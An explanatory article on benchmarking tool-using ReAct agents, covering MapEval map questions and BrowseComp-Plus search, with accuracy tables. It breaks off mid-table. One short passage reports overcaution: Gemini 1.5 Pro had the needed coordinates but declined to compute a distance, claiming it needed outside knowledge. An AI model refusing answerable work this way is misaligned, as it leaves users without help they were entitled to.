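# Evaluating tool-using ReAct agents on external APIs: how tool complexity and missing context change measured accuracy

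## How a ReAct agent answers a question through an outside service

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call other software, such as a map service, a search engine or a company database, before it answers. Researchers test these agents on questions with known answers and measure the percentage they get right. That percentage depends on the model, the service it calls, how that service is described to it, the program that connects the two, and the rule for marking answers. A model that does well when the question includes the relevant facts often does worse when it has to fetch them.

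### The parts

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It generates small chunks of text called tokens, choosing each one based on everything before it. Developers set the model's internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a very large body of text, and the weights then stay fixed until someone trains it again. On its own, a model therefore has only a rough record of its training text and nothing more recent. It cannot look up, for example, whether a museum changed its hours last week.

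An application programming interface (API) is an agreed format in which one program can request something from another. Through the Google Maps APIs, for example, a program can send a place name or identifier and receive an address, a route or a list of restaurants. A language model produces only text, so it cannot send such a request itself. Developers therefore write a program that detects requests in the model's output, carries them out and adds the replies to the prompt. Each function the model may request is a tool, one request is a tool call, and the reply is an observation.

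The model learns which tools exist from a schema in the prompt, a machine-readable description of each tool's name and arguments. *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a test built on map questions, gave its agents five tools. The schema for one of them, NearbySearch, lists four arguments: a place identifier, a business type, an ordering rule and a radius in metres. The radius is required when ordering by prominence and not allowed when ordering by distance. The schema is also inconsistent about the default ordering, which is distance in the machine-readable field but prominence in the description next to it. The model has no access to the tool's code, so it has to guess which is right.

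The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompt, the tools, the program that runs the loop, the rules for retrying, and a step limit that stops a run after a fixed number of turns. The limit is there because models get stuck in loops. *Agent Basics*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns users of the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, to always cap messages, tokens or time when using its basic agent.

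Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so each question on a 300-question test counts for a third of a percentage point. Tests differ in what they count as correct. In MapEval, the model has to pick the right option from a short list. Other tests compare the model's own words with a stored answer and accept only an exact match.

### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two techniques that researchers had mostly studied separately. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers but has no contact with the outside world. The other was prompting a model to issue commands to an environment with little or no written reasoning in between. A ReAct agent writes a thought, takes an action, reads the observation, and repeats these steps until it decides to answer.

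The formal version starts from an ordinary agent. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$ from a set of allowed actions $A$. Everything up to that point is its context:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible action $a_t$ in the context $c_t$. When the agent runs on a language model, the model is the policy, the prompt is the context, and the text the model writes next is the action. The set $A$ of possible actions is usually small. For the map agents, it contains the five tools and a final answer.

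ReAct enlarges this set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. Any piece of text now counts as an action, and an action from $L$ is a thought. A thought goes nowhere. No server receives it, nothing in the environment changes, and no observation comes back. Its only effect is on the context, which grows by one item:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A tool call, by contrast, leaves the agent and brings something back, so the next context contains both the call and a new observation.

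Writing a thought helps the model because it chooses each command based on the text in its context, even though the thought is not sent to anyone. Working out the right command from a long record of observations can take a lot of inference. By writing a thought, the model does part of that inference first and can read the result at the next step. Yao and colleagues compared prompts with and without thoughts in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Without thoughts, the model picked up a knife, tried to clean it at a sink it had not yet walked to, and then kept repeating the same useless commands. With thoughts, it picked up a knife, wrote that it should go to the sink next, and finished the task. The best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with actions alone.

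Wrong thoughts persist in the same way. In a variant of the game agent that allowed only thoughts about the goal and the current subgoal, the model wrote that it needed to find a clean knife. It then picked up a dirty one, apparently treated it as clean, and spent the rest of the run trying to put the knife on a counter where it already was.

Since $L$ is unlimited, an agent can't realistically learn a good policy over it from scratch. Yao and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that already assigned high probability to sensible text, and did not change its weights. They put a few hand-written runs containing thoughts, actions and observations in the prompt, and the model imitated the pattern.

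### One run, from question to answer

Dihan and colleagues print a full run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was asked "Can I visit The Great Pyramid of Giza at 5:00 PM Saturday?" The options were yes and no. The run took two tool calls and could have gone wrong in at least seven places.

1. The model chose to look the answer up. The prompt told it to use tools if necessary and to respond directly if appropriate, so it was free to answer from memory. That answer might have been out of date, and even a correct one would have revealed nothing about its use of tools.

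2. It wrote a PlaceSearch call with a name and an address. The question contains no address. The model supplied one, down to the district of Giza, from its training. That works for the most famous building in Egypt and less well for a pharmacy in a small town. The call also had to be valid JSON, a notation of braces and quotation marks, with exactly one action in it, or the scaffold could not have read it.

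3. PlaceSearch passed the query to Google's text search, took the first place on the list and returned its identifier, a string of 27 characters. The model never saw the other results. If the first hit had been a hotel named after the pyramid, the string would have looked just as plausible.

4. The model copied the identifier into a PlaceDetails call. One wrong character would have broken the lookup.

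5. PlaceDetails returned an address, coordinates, a rating of 4.6 and the opening hours, 8:00 AM to 4:30 PM every day. The address was the model's first chance to notice a wrong place. The hours themselves could have been missing or stale. Dihan and colleagues guarded against changes by storing Google's replies, a protection that an agent on the live service does not have.

6. The model compared 5:00 PM with 4:30 PM and concluded that the pyramid would be closed. This looks too easy to fail, but models do fail at it. On another MapEval question, with the hours printed in the prompt, the same model noted that the Metropolitan Museum closes at 5:00 PM on Mondays and in the same sentence called a visit from 3:00 to 6:00 possible. (Dihan and colleagues describe the schedule it chose as the correct option, which is a separate problem.)

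7. It submitted "2" as its final answer, and the scoring program had to match that to "No". In another printed run the same model submitted "Option1" instead. A scoring program that accepted only bare digits would have marked that wrong whatever the reasoning behind it.

Small risks add up along such a chain. If each of the seven points independently had a 95% chance of going right, all seven would go right in about 70% of runs. Real runs succeed a little more often than this, because a model can notice a failed search and try again. Scoring can also raise measured accuracy, because an agent that got everything wrong would still pick the right option on a yes-or-no question about half the time.

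Most map questions need more steps than this one. To work out how many sights in Tokyo a visitor can reach on foot in three and a half hours, the agent needs identifiers for the hostel and each of the four sights, then the walking times between them. When no valid route existed between two places, agents often kept repeating the request with the same arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, hit the step limit 16 times in MapEval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

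### What the 2022 experiments found

The scores from the original tests of ReAct on factual questions are now out of date, but the tests are still worth reviewing because Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failed runs and sorted them by cause.

Yao and colleagues used two datasets. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, such as which of two magazines started first, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one. In FEVER, the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information to decide. Both datasets normally come with supporting paragraphs, but Yao and colleagues withheld them, so the model had to rely on memory or search.

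Yao and colleagues gave the ReAct agent a deliberately weak Wikipedia tool with three actions. The search action returned the first five sentences of a page if the model gave its exact title, and otherwise up to five similar titles. The lookup action returned the next sentence on the page containing a given string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. The finish action submitted the answer. Software that was much better at finding passages already existed, but Yao and colleagues wanted to imitate a person using Wikipedia and force the model to find its way by explicit reasoning. The ReAct scores below therefore come from an agent with a weak search tool.

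| Method (PaLM-540B unless noted) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority vote of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
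| Best specially trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On FEVER, access to Wikipedia helped ReAct beat reasoning alone by 4.6 points. Claims there can depend on one small detail. For the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, the ReAct agent searched, found the year 2007 and refuted the claim, while the reasoning-only model relied on memory and accepted the wrong year. Search does not always help, though. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 2 points below reasoning alone and slightly below answering directly with no reasoning or search. The two methods that combined memory and search did best, presumably because memory and search fail on partly different questions.

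To find out why, Yao and colleagues drew 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA runs for each of the two methods and labelled them by hand. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning, 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, and 29% to answers that were right in substance but did not match the stored label. These percentages are approximate, since none of them corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 50. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's.

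The reasoning errors include a pattern particular to ReAct, in which the model keeps repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was always choosing the most probable next token. That is plausible, because when the context is full of repetition, more repetition is most likely to come next. Longer runs would not have fixed these errors. Yao and colleagues set the limit at 7 steps for HotpotQA and 5 for FEVER after finding that more steps did not improve the scores, and fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA runs needed all 7.

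The search failures are due in large part to the tool. On a question about the goddess Frigg, the model searched for "goddess frigg" and got an error with a list of similar titles, because the page is called "Frigg". A modern search engine would have returned the page. With a better search tool, the same model would have answered some of that 23% correctly.

Some answers in the third group counted as wrong only because of how they were marked. One question asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. The agent settled on the psychologist Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli", but the stored label was "Israel-American", so the answer was marked wrong. If the hand-labelled shares hold for all the wrong answers, counting such cases as right would raise the accuracy of both ReAct and reasoning alone to just under 50% and shrink the 2-point gap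 between them to less than one point.

Correct answers also needed checking because the agent could reach them through faulty reasoning. One question asked which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent instead found a district of Venice and a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco was older, and was marked correct. About 6% of ReAct's correct answers relied on invented facts or reasoning like this, compared with 14% when the model used reasoning alone.

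### What agents in 2026 keep

Agents still use the ReAct loop but no longer need the prompts that first produced it. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call ReAct a canonical control loop for agents steered by prompting and describe two later waves of work. From about 2023, developers trained models on example tool calls, so the models learned the skill instead of relying on the prompt for it. Since 2024, many have used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs as the model practises multi-step tool use.

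*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's commercial programming agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tool schemas. The model replies with separate labelled items, such as its reasoning or a function call. A function call has separate fields for the tool's name and arguments, so the program no longer has to extract a command from prose. The program carries out the call, appends the output and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes an ordinary message to the user. Each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the previous one, so it grows almost exactly as the context $c_t$ does in the 2022 formulation.

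Some later changes affect testing. Codex stores the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block. Anyone repeating the 2022 hand-labelling from these records would be reading the summary, and might not be able to tell a reasoning error from a bad search. A single request can also lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may produce more text than the model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the conversation with a much shorter version, so the context is no longer a complete record of what the agent did.

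Agents also differ in how they end a run. Codex stops when the model stops calling tools. Inspect's standard agent, called react() after the 2022 work, instead requires the model to call a special submit() tool. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, this is because models sometimes say they will call a tool and then don't, and stopping there would record a failure that the model could easily have avoided. The same page recommends the ReAct agent as the baseline for judging more complicated designs and describes it as surprisingly hard to beat across a varied set of tasks. UK AISI was still extending react() in its release of 31 October 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The agent's default prompt still tells the model to do some reasoning before it acts.

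## The same map questions with facts supplied and with tools

The Giza run shows where an agent can go wrong, but one run cannot show how much fetching lowers accuracy. Measuring that requires testing the same model on the same questions with and without fetching. Dihan and colleagues built MapEval around this comparison. In the supplied-context condition, they included the relevant Google Maps facts in the prompt. In the tool condition, they gave the model tools to look up the facts instead. All 11 models tested both ways scored lower with tools.

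### The questions and the two conditions

The test has 300 multiple-choice questions in five categories. Of these, 64 require facts about particular places, such as the direction of Victoria Falls from Harare. Another 83 are about what is near a place, such as restaurants around the Louvre rated above 4.0. The 66 routing questions are about details of a route, such as where a driver should go after reaching a certain road. The 67 trip questions require a schedule or an order of visits that fits opening hours and travel times. The last 20 cannot be answered from the map data. For example, one asks which road between two districts of Warsaw avoids flooding in heavy rain, and the correct choice is that the question is unanswerable.

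*MapQaTor* (Dihan, Ali and Parvez, 2025) describes the web tool that the annotators used to write the questions. An annotator searched for places, nearby businesses or routes through Google's APIs, and the tool stored every reply. The annotator then wrote a question, with a set of options, that those replies could answer. Google's replies averaged 17,534 characters per question, much of it formatting and metadata, so the tool condensed them into plain text averaging 2,536 characters. The models received this condensed text in the supplied-context condition.

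For a question about an afternoon in New York, the supplied text listed the Metropolitan Museum's opening hours, nearby cafes in order of distance, and the walking time to several of them. Someone had already decided to look for cafes, sort them by distance and check the walks. In the tool condition the agent has to make those decisions itself, so switching from the text to tools removes that person's search work as well as the facts.

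In the tool condition, Dihan and colleagues used zero-shot ReAct agents, whose prompt described the format and the five map tools but, unlike the 2022 ReAct prompts, contained no worked examples. Both conditions used the same questions and answer options, and they drew largely on the same data because the tools mostly returned the stored replies.

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. In the paper on *DATUM*, a system for checking spatial reasoning, Wang (2026) examined a question that asked whether the Little Mermaid statue is north, east, south or west of Copenhagen Central Station. The statue lies at a bearing of 44.0 degrees, one degree inside the northern quarter of the compass. But its longitude differs from the station's by more degrees than its latitude does, so a model that compares the raw coordinates can reasonably choose east. A question like this can lower a model's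 score in either condition, so it does little to explain the gap between them.

Two members of the research team who had not written the questions also answered all 300, and the reported human score is 86.67%. MapEval describes this as the better of the two people's scores, while *MapQaTor* describes it as their average. Both people could look at an embedded map, while the models had only text. Dihan and colleagues print the same 86.67% beside the agents' scores because the questions are the same, but the two people did not have to answer through the agent's tools, so the number measures how well people answer with the facts supplied.

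### Overall accuracy

The models in the comparison are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. How much the scores fell, and how unevenly, is still informative.

| Model | Facts supplied (%) | Tools (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.33 | 64.00 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.33 | 43.33 | −23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63.33 | 48.67 | −14.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 62.33 | 53.67 | −8.7 |
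| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.00 | 37.67 | −23.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.67 | 41.67 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.33 | 39.67 | −18.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.00 | 23.00 | −28.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.33 | 27.00 | −20.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.00 | 27.67 | −15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.67 | 27.33 | −10.3 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 16.5 points. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure in its re-analysis of twelve benchmarks for map and satellite-image agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 7 fewer of the 300 questions correctly, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini answered 84 fewer correctly.

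With the facts supplied, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied at 199 correct answers. With tools, Claude was ahead by 62 answers, or almost 21 percentage points. Someone choosing between the two for a map agent would have had no reason to prefer either based on the supplied-facts scores alone. The gap between proprietary and open-weight models also widened with tools. Llama 3.1 70B, the best open-weight model with facts supplied, was 5 points behind Claude in that condition and 26 points behind with tools.

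The bottom four models were the same in both conditions, so scores with facts supplied were still some guide to which models would make good agents. The order within those four changed, however. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model with facts supplied, finished above GPT-4o-mini with tools. GPT-4o-mini scored 23%, no better than random guessing among four options, but it was not necessarily guessing. Random guessing submits an answer to every question, while an agent scores zero on any question where it runs out of steps or returns an unreadable answer.

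### Where the answers were lost

Results differed greatly between categories. In the table below, the averages cover all 11 models, and the last two columns show Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

| Category (questions) | Average, facts (%) | Average, tools (%) | Change (points) | Claude, facts (%) | Claude, tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place information (64) | 58.9 | 50.1 | −8.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
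| Nearby places (83) | 65.2 | 32.3 | −32.9 | 73.5 | 55.4 |
| Routing (66) | 63.6 | 40.8 | −22.9 | 75.8 | 65.2 |
| Trips (67) | 40.2 | 40.3 | +0.1 | 49.3 | 71.6 |
| Unanswerable (20) | 35.5 | 27.3 | −8.2 | 40.0 | 55.0 |

Together, the 11 models got 545 fewer answers right with tools than with facts supplied. Questions about nearby places account for 300 of those, although they make up just over a quarter of the test. Dihan and colleagues report that accuracy in this category fell from 74.70% to 55.42%, which understates the drop because it compares the best scores of different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o shared the best score with facts supplied, while Claude had the best score with tools. Claude went from 73.49% to 55.42%, GPT-4o from 74.70% to 40.96%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74.70% to 30.12%.

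Nearby questions are probably the worst affected because they depend most on the annotator's search work. With the facts supplied, the model filters or counts a finished list, which often includes ratings and opening hours. An agent has to produce the list first with NearbySearch, which has the most complicated arguments of the five tools. If it searches for the wrong type of place or within the wrong distance, it gets a list that looks normal but contains the wrong places.

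Place information questions need fewer tool calls, and many take the same two as the Giza run. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 42 of the 64 right both with the facts supplied and with tools, so a general inability to call tools doesn't explain its sharp drop on other types of question. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 17 correct with the facts supplied to 25 with tools, possibly because the details tool returns a few lines about one place, while the supplied text could run to 1,500 words.

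Routing fell by 23 points on average, and some of that came from the endless requests for non-existent routes.

The 20 unanswerable questions are too few to support strong conclusions, since each one is worth 5 percentage points. The direction of the average change makes sense, though, because a model that has the text can check whether it contains the fact, while an agent that finds nothing cannot easily tell whether the fact is missing from the map or the request was wrong. GPT-4o recognised 8 of the 20 with the text and 3 with tools, while Claude recognised 8 with the text and 11 with tools. The two people recognised 13, fewer than the 17 that Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised with the text.

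Claude's overall score fell only slightly because it lost 25 correct answers on places, nearby searches and routes but gained 18 on trips and unanswerable questions.

### Why trips went the other way

Dihan and colleagues report that trip accuracy improved by about 22 points in the tool condition and attribute the gain to step-by-step reasoning. That figure is Claude's gain, from 49.25% to 71.64%. Five of the 11 models improved on trips (Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral) and six got worse. The total number of correct trip answers across all 11 models rose from 296 to 297. Trips take the most tool calls, yet they were the only kind of question on which agents did not lose accuracy on average, and this needs explaining.

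One possible explanation is that fetching facts breaks the problem into smaller steps. In the printed run about sights in Tokyo, Claude requested one walking time after another, got a single line back each time, and kept a running total. The walk to the Senso-ji temple and an hour's visit would use 64 of the traveller's 210 minutes, and the next stop, Shibuya Crossing, was 2 hours and 52 minutes away on foot, more than the time left. A model with the facts supplied has to pick the same numbers out of several hundred words of addresses, hours and ratings. This might also explain why GPT-4o-mini improved slightly on trips while falling below 15% on both nearby places and routes, since a request for a travel time needs only two identifiers and a mode of transport.

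Another possible explanation, unrelated to tools, is the order of answer and reasoning. The supplied-context prompt required the model to give the number of its chosen option first and then explain it. A model that follows this format chooses an option before writing any reasoning, whereas a ReAct agent writes a thought before its final answer. Trip questions involve the most arithmetic, so answering first should reduce accuracy most on those.

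Three later results favour this second account:

- Dihan and colleagues removed the answer options and let Claude answer freely, with the facts still in the prompt and no tools. Its trip score rose from 49.25% to 67.16%, most of the way to the 71.64% it reached with tools. Its scores on places, nearby searches and routes all fell. Another model graded these free answers and made mistakes in doing so, so the exact figure is uncertain.
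- Wang reports that GPT-4o reached 75.3% on the same 300 questions with facts supplied when the prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning. In MapEval it scored 63.33%.
- Hasan, Dihan and colleagues (2025), in *MapAgent*, from largely the same research group, ran ReAct agents on the questions with the supplied text left in. On trips, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.34% this way, against 28.36% when it answered directly from the text and 19.40% when it had only tools.

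The gain on trips therefore probably comes mostly from reasoning before answering. Having to fetch the facts still lowers accuracy somewhat on these questions, and only a model that called the tools as reliably as Claude kept most of the benefit.

If the supplied-context prompt held models back, having to fetch the facts lowers accuracy by more than the table of overall scores suggests. GPT-4o scored 75.3% with chain-of-thought reasoning and 48.67% with tools, a drop of 27 points rather than 15. This figure is rough because the two scores come from different research teams, which may have used different versions of the model.

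The same prompt told models to rely strictly on the given text and use no outside knowledge. Asked for the straight-line distance from the Eiffel Tower to Mont Saint-Michel, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the coordinates of both places but declined to answer, saying the calculation needed outside knowledge or tools. The agents' prompt had no such rule.

### Testing the explanation

Dihan and colleagues attribute the losses in the tool condition to "lack of context and tool complexity". Both are plausible causes, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because every agent working without the supplied text also had to use the tools.

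Separating the effects of missing facts and tool use requires varying both whether the prompt contains the facts and whether the model works as an agent with tools. MapEval ran two of the four possible combinations. It has no closed-book condition, with neither facts nor tools, so it also can't show how many questions the models could have answered without either. This matters for famous sights, whose locations and opening hours may be in a model's training text.

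Hasan and colleagues ran a third test, giving the text to ReAct agents that used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, was not among MapEval's agents.

| Condition | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all questions (%) | Qwen2.5-72B, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt, direct answer | 37.67 | 57.00 |
| Facts in the prompt, ReAct agent | 42.25 | 58.44 |
| No facts in the prompt, ReAct agent with tools | 27.33 | 41.56 |

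With the facts in the prompt, switching from a direct answer to a ReAct agent raised accuracy by almost 5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Qwen. Removing the facts then lowered the agents' accuracy by 15 and 17 points. So the ReAct format was not the problem, at least for these two models. Some of the new percentages do not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 300, so they may be averages over several runs, and small differences between them mean little.

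This still doesn't separate lack of context from tool complexity. An agent with the text in its prompt has little need to call a tool, so hard-to-use tools can do it little harm. Without the text, the agent depends on its calls for the facts. The service held the necessary facts for most questions, so a missing fact usually means a bad request, a wrong first hit or a run that stopped early. Lack of context is therefore often a result of tool complexity, not a separate cause. Angelidis and colleagues attribute the whole drop to retrieval, which is true if retrieval includes choosing a tool, filling in its arguments and reading the reply, but this doesn't identify which of those steps a developer should fix.

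A cleaner experiment would keep the agent and the questions fixed and change one part at a time. For example, researchers could give the agent the right place identifiers but let it choose the calls, or make the right calls for it and give it the unedited replies. They should also compare results from the unedited replies with results from the condensed text, because the annotators' tool had cut the material by about 85% before any model received it.

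The way Dihan and colleagues chose the questions may also have distorted the gap. While building the test, they ran a range of models on candidate questions and discarded those that most models answered easily. They also re-examined the questions that most models failed and corrected inconsistencies. They apparently did this with the facts supplied. Discarding easy questions lowers the supplied-context scores, and it may have narrowed the gap. If the discarded questions averaged 90% with facts and 60% with tools, putting 100 of them back would widen the average fall from 16.5 points to about 20. If they averaged 90% and 80%, the fall would shrink to about 15. The first case seems more likely, because a question that is easy to answer from a prepared text may be hard to look up. This is an inference, since Dihan and colleagues do not report scores for the questions they removed.

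### Newer models on the same questions

Later models have raised both scores. With the facts supplied, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, reached 88.3% with chain-of-thought reasoning, according to Wang, and 91.0% with Spatial CoT, a prompting method that guides the model through basic spatial concepts. Both results are above the human score of 86.67%. MapEval's statement that every model trails people by more than 20 points is therefore out of date when the facts are supplied.

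*Spatial-Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 71.88% with tools, including 75.76% on routing and 77.61% on trips. That is 8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in MapEval and about 16 below GPT-5's chain-of-thought score with the facts supplied. This second gap is about as wide as the 2024 average, but the match is partly luck. The agent is a newer design than MapEval's, and Angelidis and colleagues infer from the published percentages that its score covers only the 280 answerable questions. They also found that its category scores average 73.08%, not 71.88%.

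Angelidis and colleagues report that 79.4% of the failures analysed for the newer agent, *Spatial-Agent*, came from faulty API data or search results that did not match the question. Another 10.3% were wrong answers after every step had run correctly. None of the failures came from the agent's plan.

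## Missing context: finding the evidence as against using it

An agent that gives the wrong closing time for a museum may have failed to find the right page, or it may have found the page and misread it. MapEval's average drop of 16.5 points combines these two failures. They need different fixes, because a better search tool won't help a model that misreads the page.

Probability offers a way to keep them apart. Let $E$ be the event that the agent obtained sufficient evidence to answer a question, and $\neg E$ the event that it did not. Then

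$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E)\,P(\text{correct} \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(\text{correct} \mid \neg E)$$

$P(E)$ is the finding rate. $P(\text{correct} \mid E)$ is the use rate, the share of questions the agent gets right once it has the evidence. $P(\text{correct} \mid \neg E)$ is the unsupported rate, the share it gets right without the evidence.

Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one finds evidence more often and the other uses it better. Suppose one agent finds enough evidence on half of the questions, answers 90% of those correctly, and gets 10% of the rest right. It scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Another finds enough evidence on 80% of the questions, answers only 60% of those correctly, and also gets 10% of the rest right. It scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%.

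The formula needs a definition of "sufficient". *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The supported answer can be false, so a page with outdated opening hours counts as sufficient even though it leads to a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues wanted a test that works when nobody knows the right answer yet. Most other studies use a cruder test, which checks the context against a list of documents that people have labelled in advance as supporting the correct answer.

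Those labels make an oracle-context test possible, in which the researcher skips the search and puts the labelled documents straight into the prompt. Every question then has its evidence, so $P(E) = 1$, the last term of the formula disappears, and the measured accuracy is an estimate of the use rate. The estimate is inexact because it averages over all questions, while an agent's use rate covers only the questions where its search succeeded, which are probably easier.

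### BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that allows both measurements. The test builds on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions that are hard to research but have short, easily checked answers. A typical question lists several clues about an unnamed person or institution and asks for the name.

Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model, and told it to find web pages supporting every clue. They dropped 261 questions because o3 returned nothing usable or because they could not download a page it cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the other 1,005, and 830 passed. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent those to Google, and added the pages that came back. The collection is fixed at 100,195 documents.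 Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 gold documents that contain the final answer.

Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues compared several search methods, including BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural model that turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's, so it can match paraphrases. In the oracle test, the model received all the labelled documents and did not search.

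| Model and search method | Accuracy when searching (%) | Accuracy with evidence supplied (%) | Implied finding rate (%) | Labelled evidence documents found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, BM25 | 14.58 | 93.49 | 15.6 | 16.42 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.42 | 93.49 | 37.9 | 36.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.49 | 83.25 | 4.2 | 3.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 83.25 | 12.4 | 7.80 |

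The fourth column is calculated from the formula by assuming that the agent can never answer correctly without the evidence. The unsupported rate is then zero, and the finding rate is the accuracy when searching divided by the accuracy with the evidence supplied. For GPT-4.1 with BM25, that is 0.1458 / 0.9349, or about 16%. On this assumption, the agent lacked sufficient evidence on about five out of six questions, and those questions account for nearly all of its errors.

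The last column, which Chen and colleagues measured directly, is close to these estimates. The match is partly luck, because the column gives the average share of labelled documents found, and an agent may need only some of them to answer. *CORE* (2026), which describes a newer search agent, uses this to explain why document recall can fall below accuracy on a version of the test whose labels include duplicate pages. Recall is already below accuracy for Qwen3-32B with the better search method, which got 10.36% of answers right and found 7.80% of the documents.

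Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, scored only 10 points below GPT-4.1 when both had the evidence. As an agent, it searched less than once per question on average, while GPT-4.1 searched about nine or ten times. This largely explains its low rate of finding the evidence.

Better tools have since greatly raised the finding rate, even for a small model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the same 830 questions. It scored 30.5% with BM25, 48.2% with an embedding search, and 73.5% with an interface that let it filter and count sets of documents before reading any. The finding rate depends on both the model and its tools, so GPT-4.1's 16% doesn't measure the model alone.

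### Correct answers without the evidence

The calculation above assumed an unsupported rate of zero. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of this in which six newer models searched the BrowseComp-Plus collection after the researchers removed every labelled document, leaving only irrelevant and misleading pages. On average, the models got 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, and none reached 10%. The rate for a single attempt must therefore lie between a quarter of that, about 1.6%, and the full 6.2%. Applying these rates to GPT-4.1 with BM25 lowers its finding rate from 16% to between 10% and 14%. Although the rates come from other models, they still support the conclusion that GPT-4.1 usually lacked the evidence.

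The same six models averaged 26.1% with no tools, so they did better without searching than when they searched in vain. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to the misleading pages drawing agents away from answers they would otherwise have given. Joren and colleagues found a compatible result in older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when it had no retrieved text, but only 52% when it had some. Retrieved text seems to make a model more willing to answer, whether or not the text contains the answer.

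On easier tests, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the supplied text was insufficient. They read through such cases to see why. Some questions were yes-or-no or offered two choices, such as which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the text gave part of the answer and the model knew the rest, or the model knew the whole answer from training.

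Models can more easily answer multiple-choice map questions without the facts than BrowseComp questions. On MapEval, GPT-4o scored 48.67% with tools and 63.33% with the facts supplied. Dividing the first score by the second gives a finding rate of 77%, which assumes the model is never right without the facts. If it instead guessed among four options whenever it lacked them, the finding rate would be 62%. The division is therefore reliable only on tests where guessing almost never succeeds.

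### Inside the search records

Accuracy alone only lets us infer how often an agent found the evidence, but its trajectory shows which documents it retrieved. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, used the BrowseComp-Plus labels to check every search by six ReAct agents. All six used the same search engine and the same two tools, one to search and one to open a full document. Each run stopped after 128 turns or 150 minutes.

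| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gold documents found (%) | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 |
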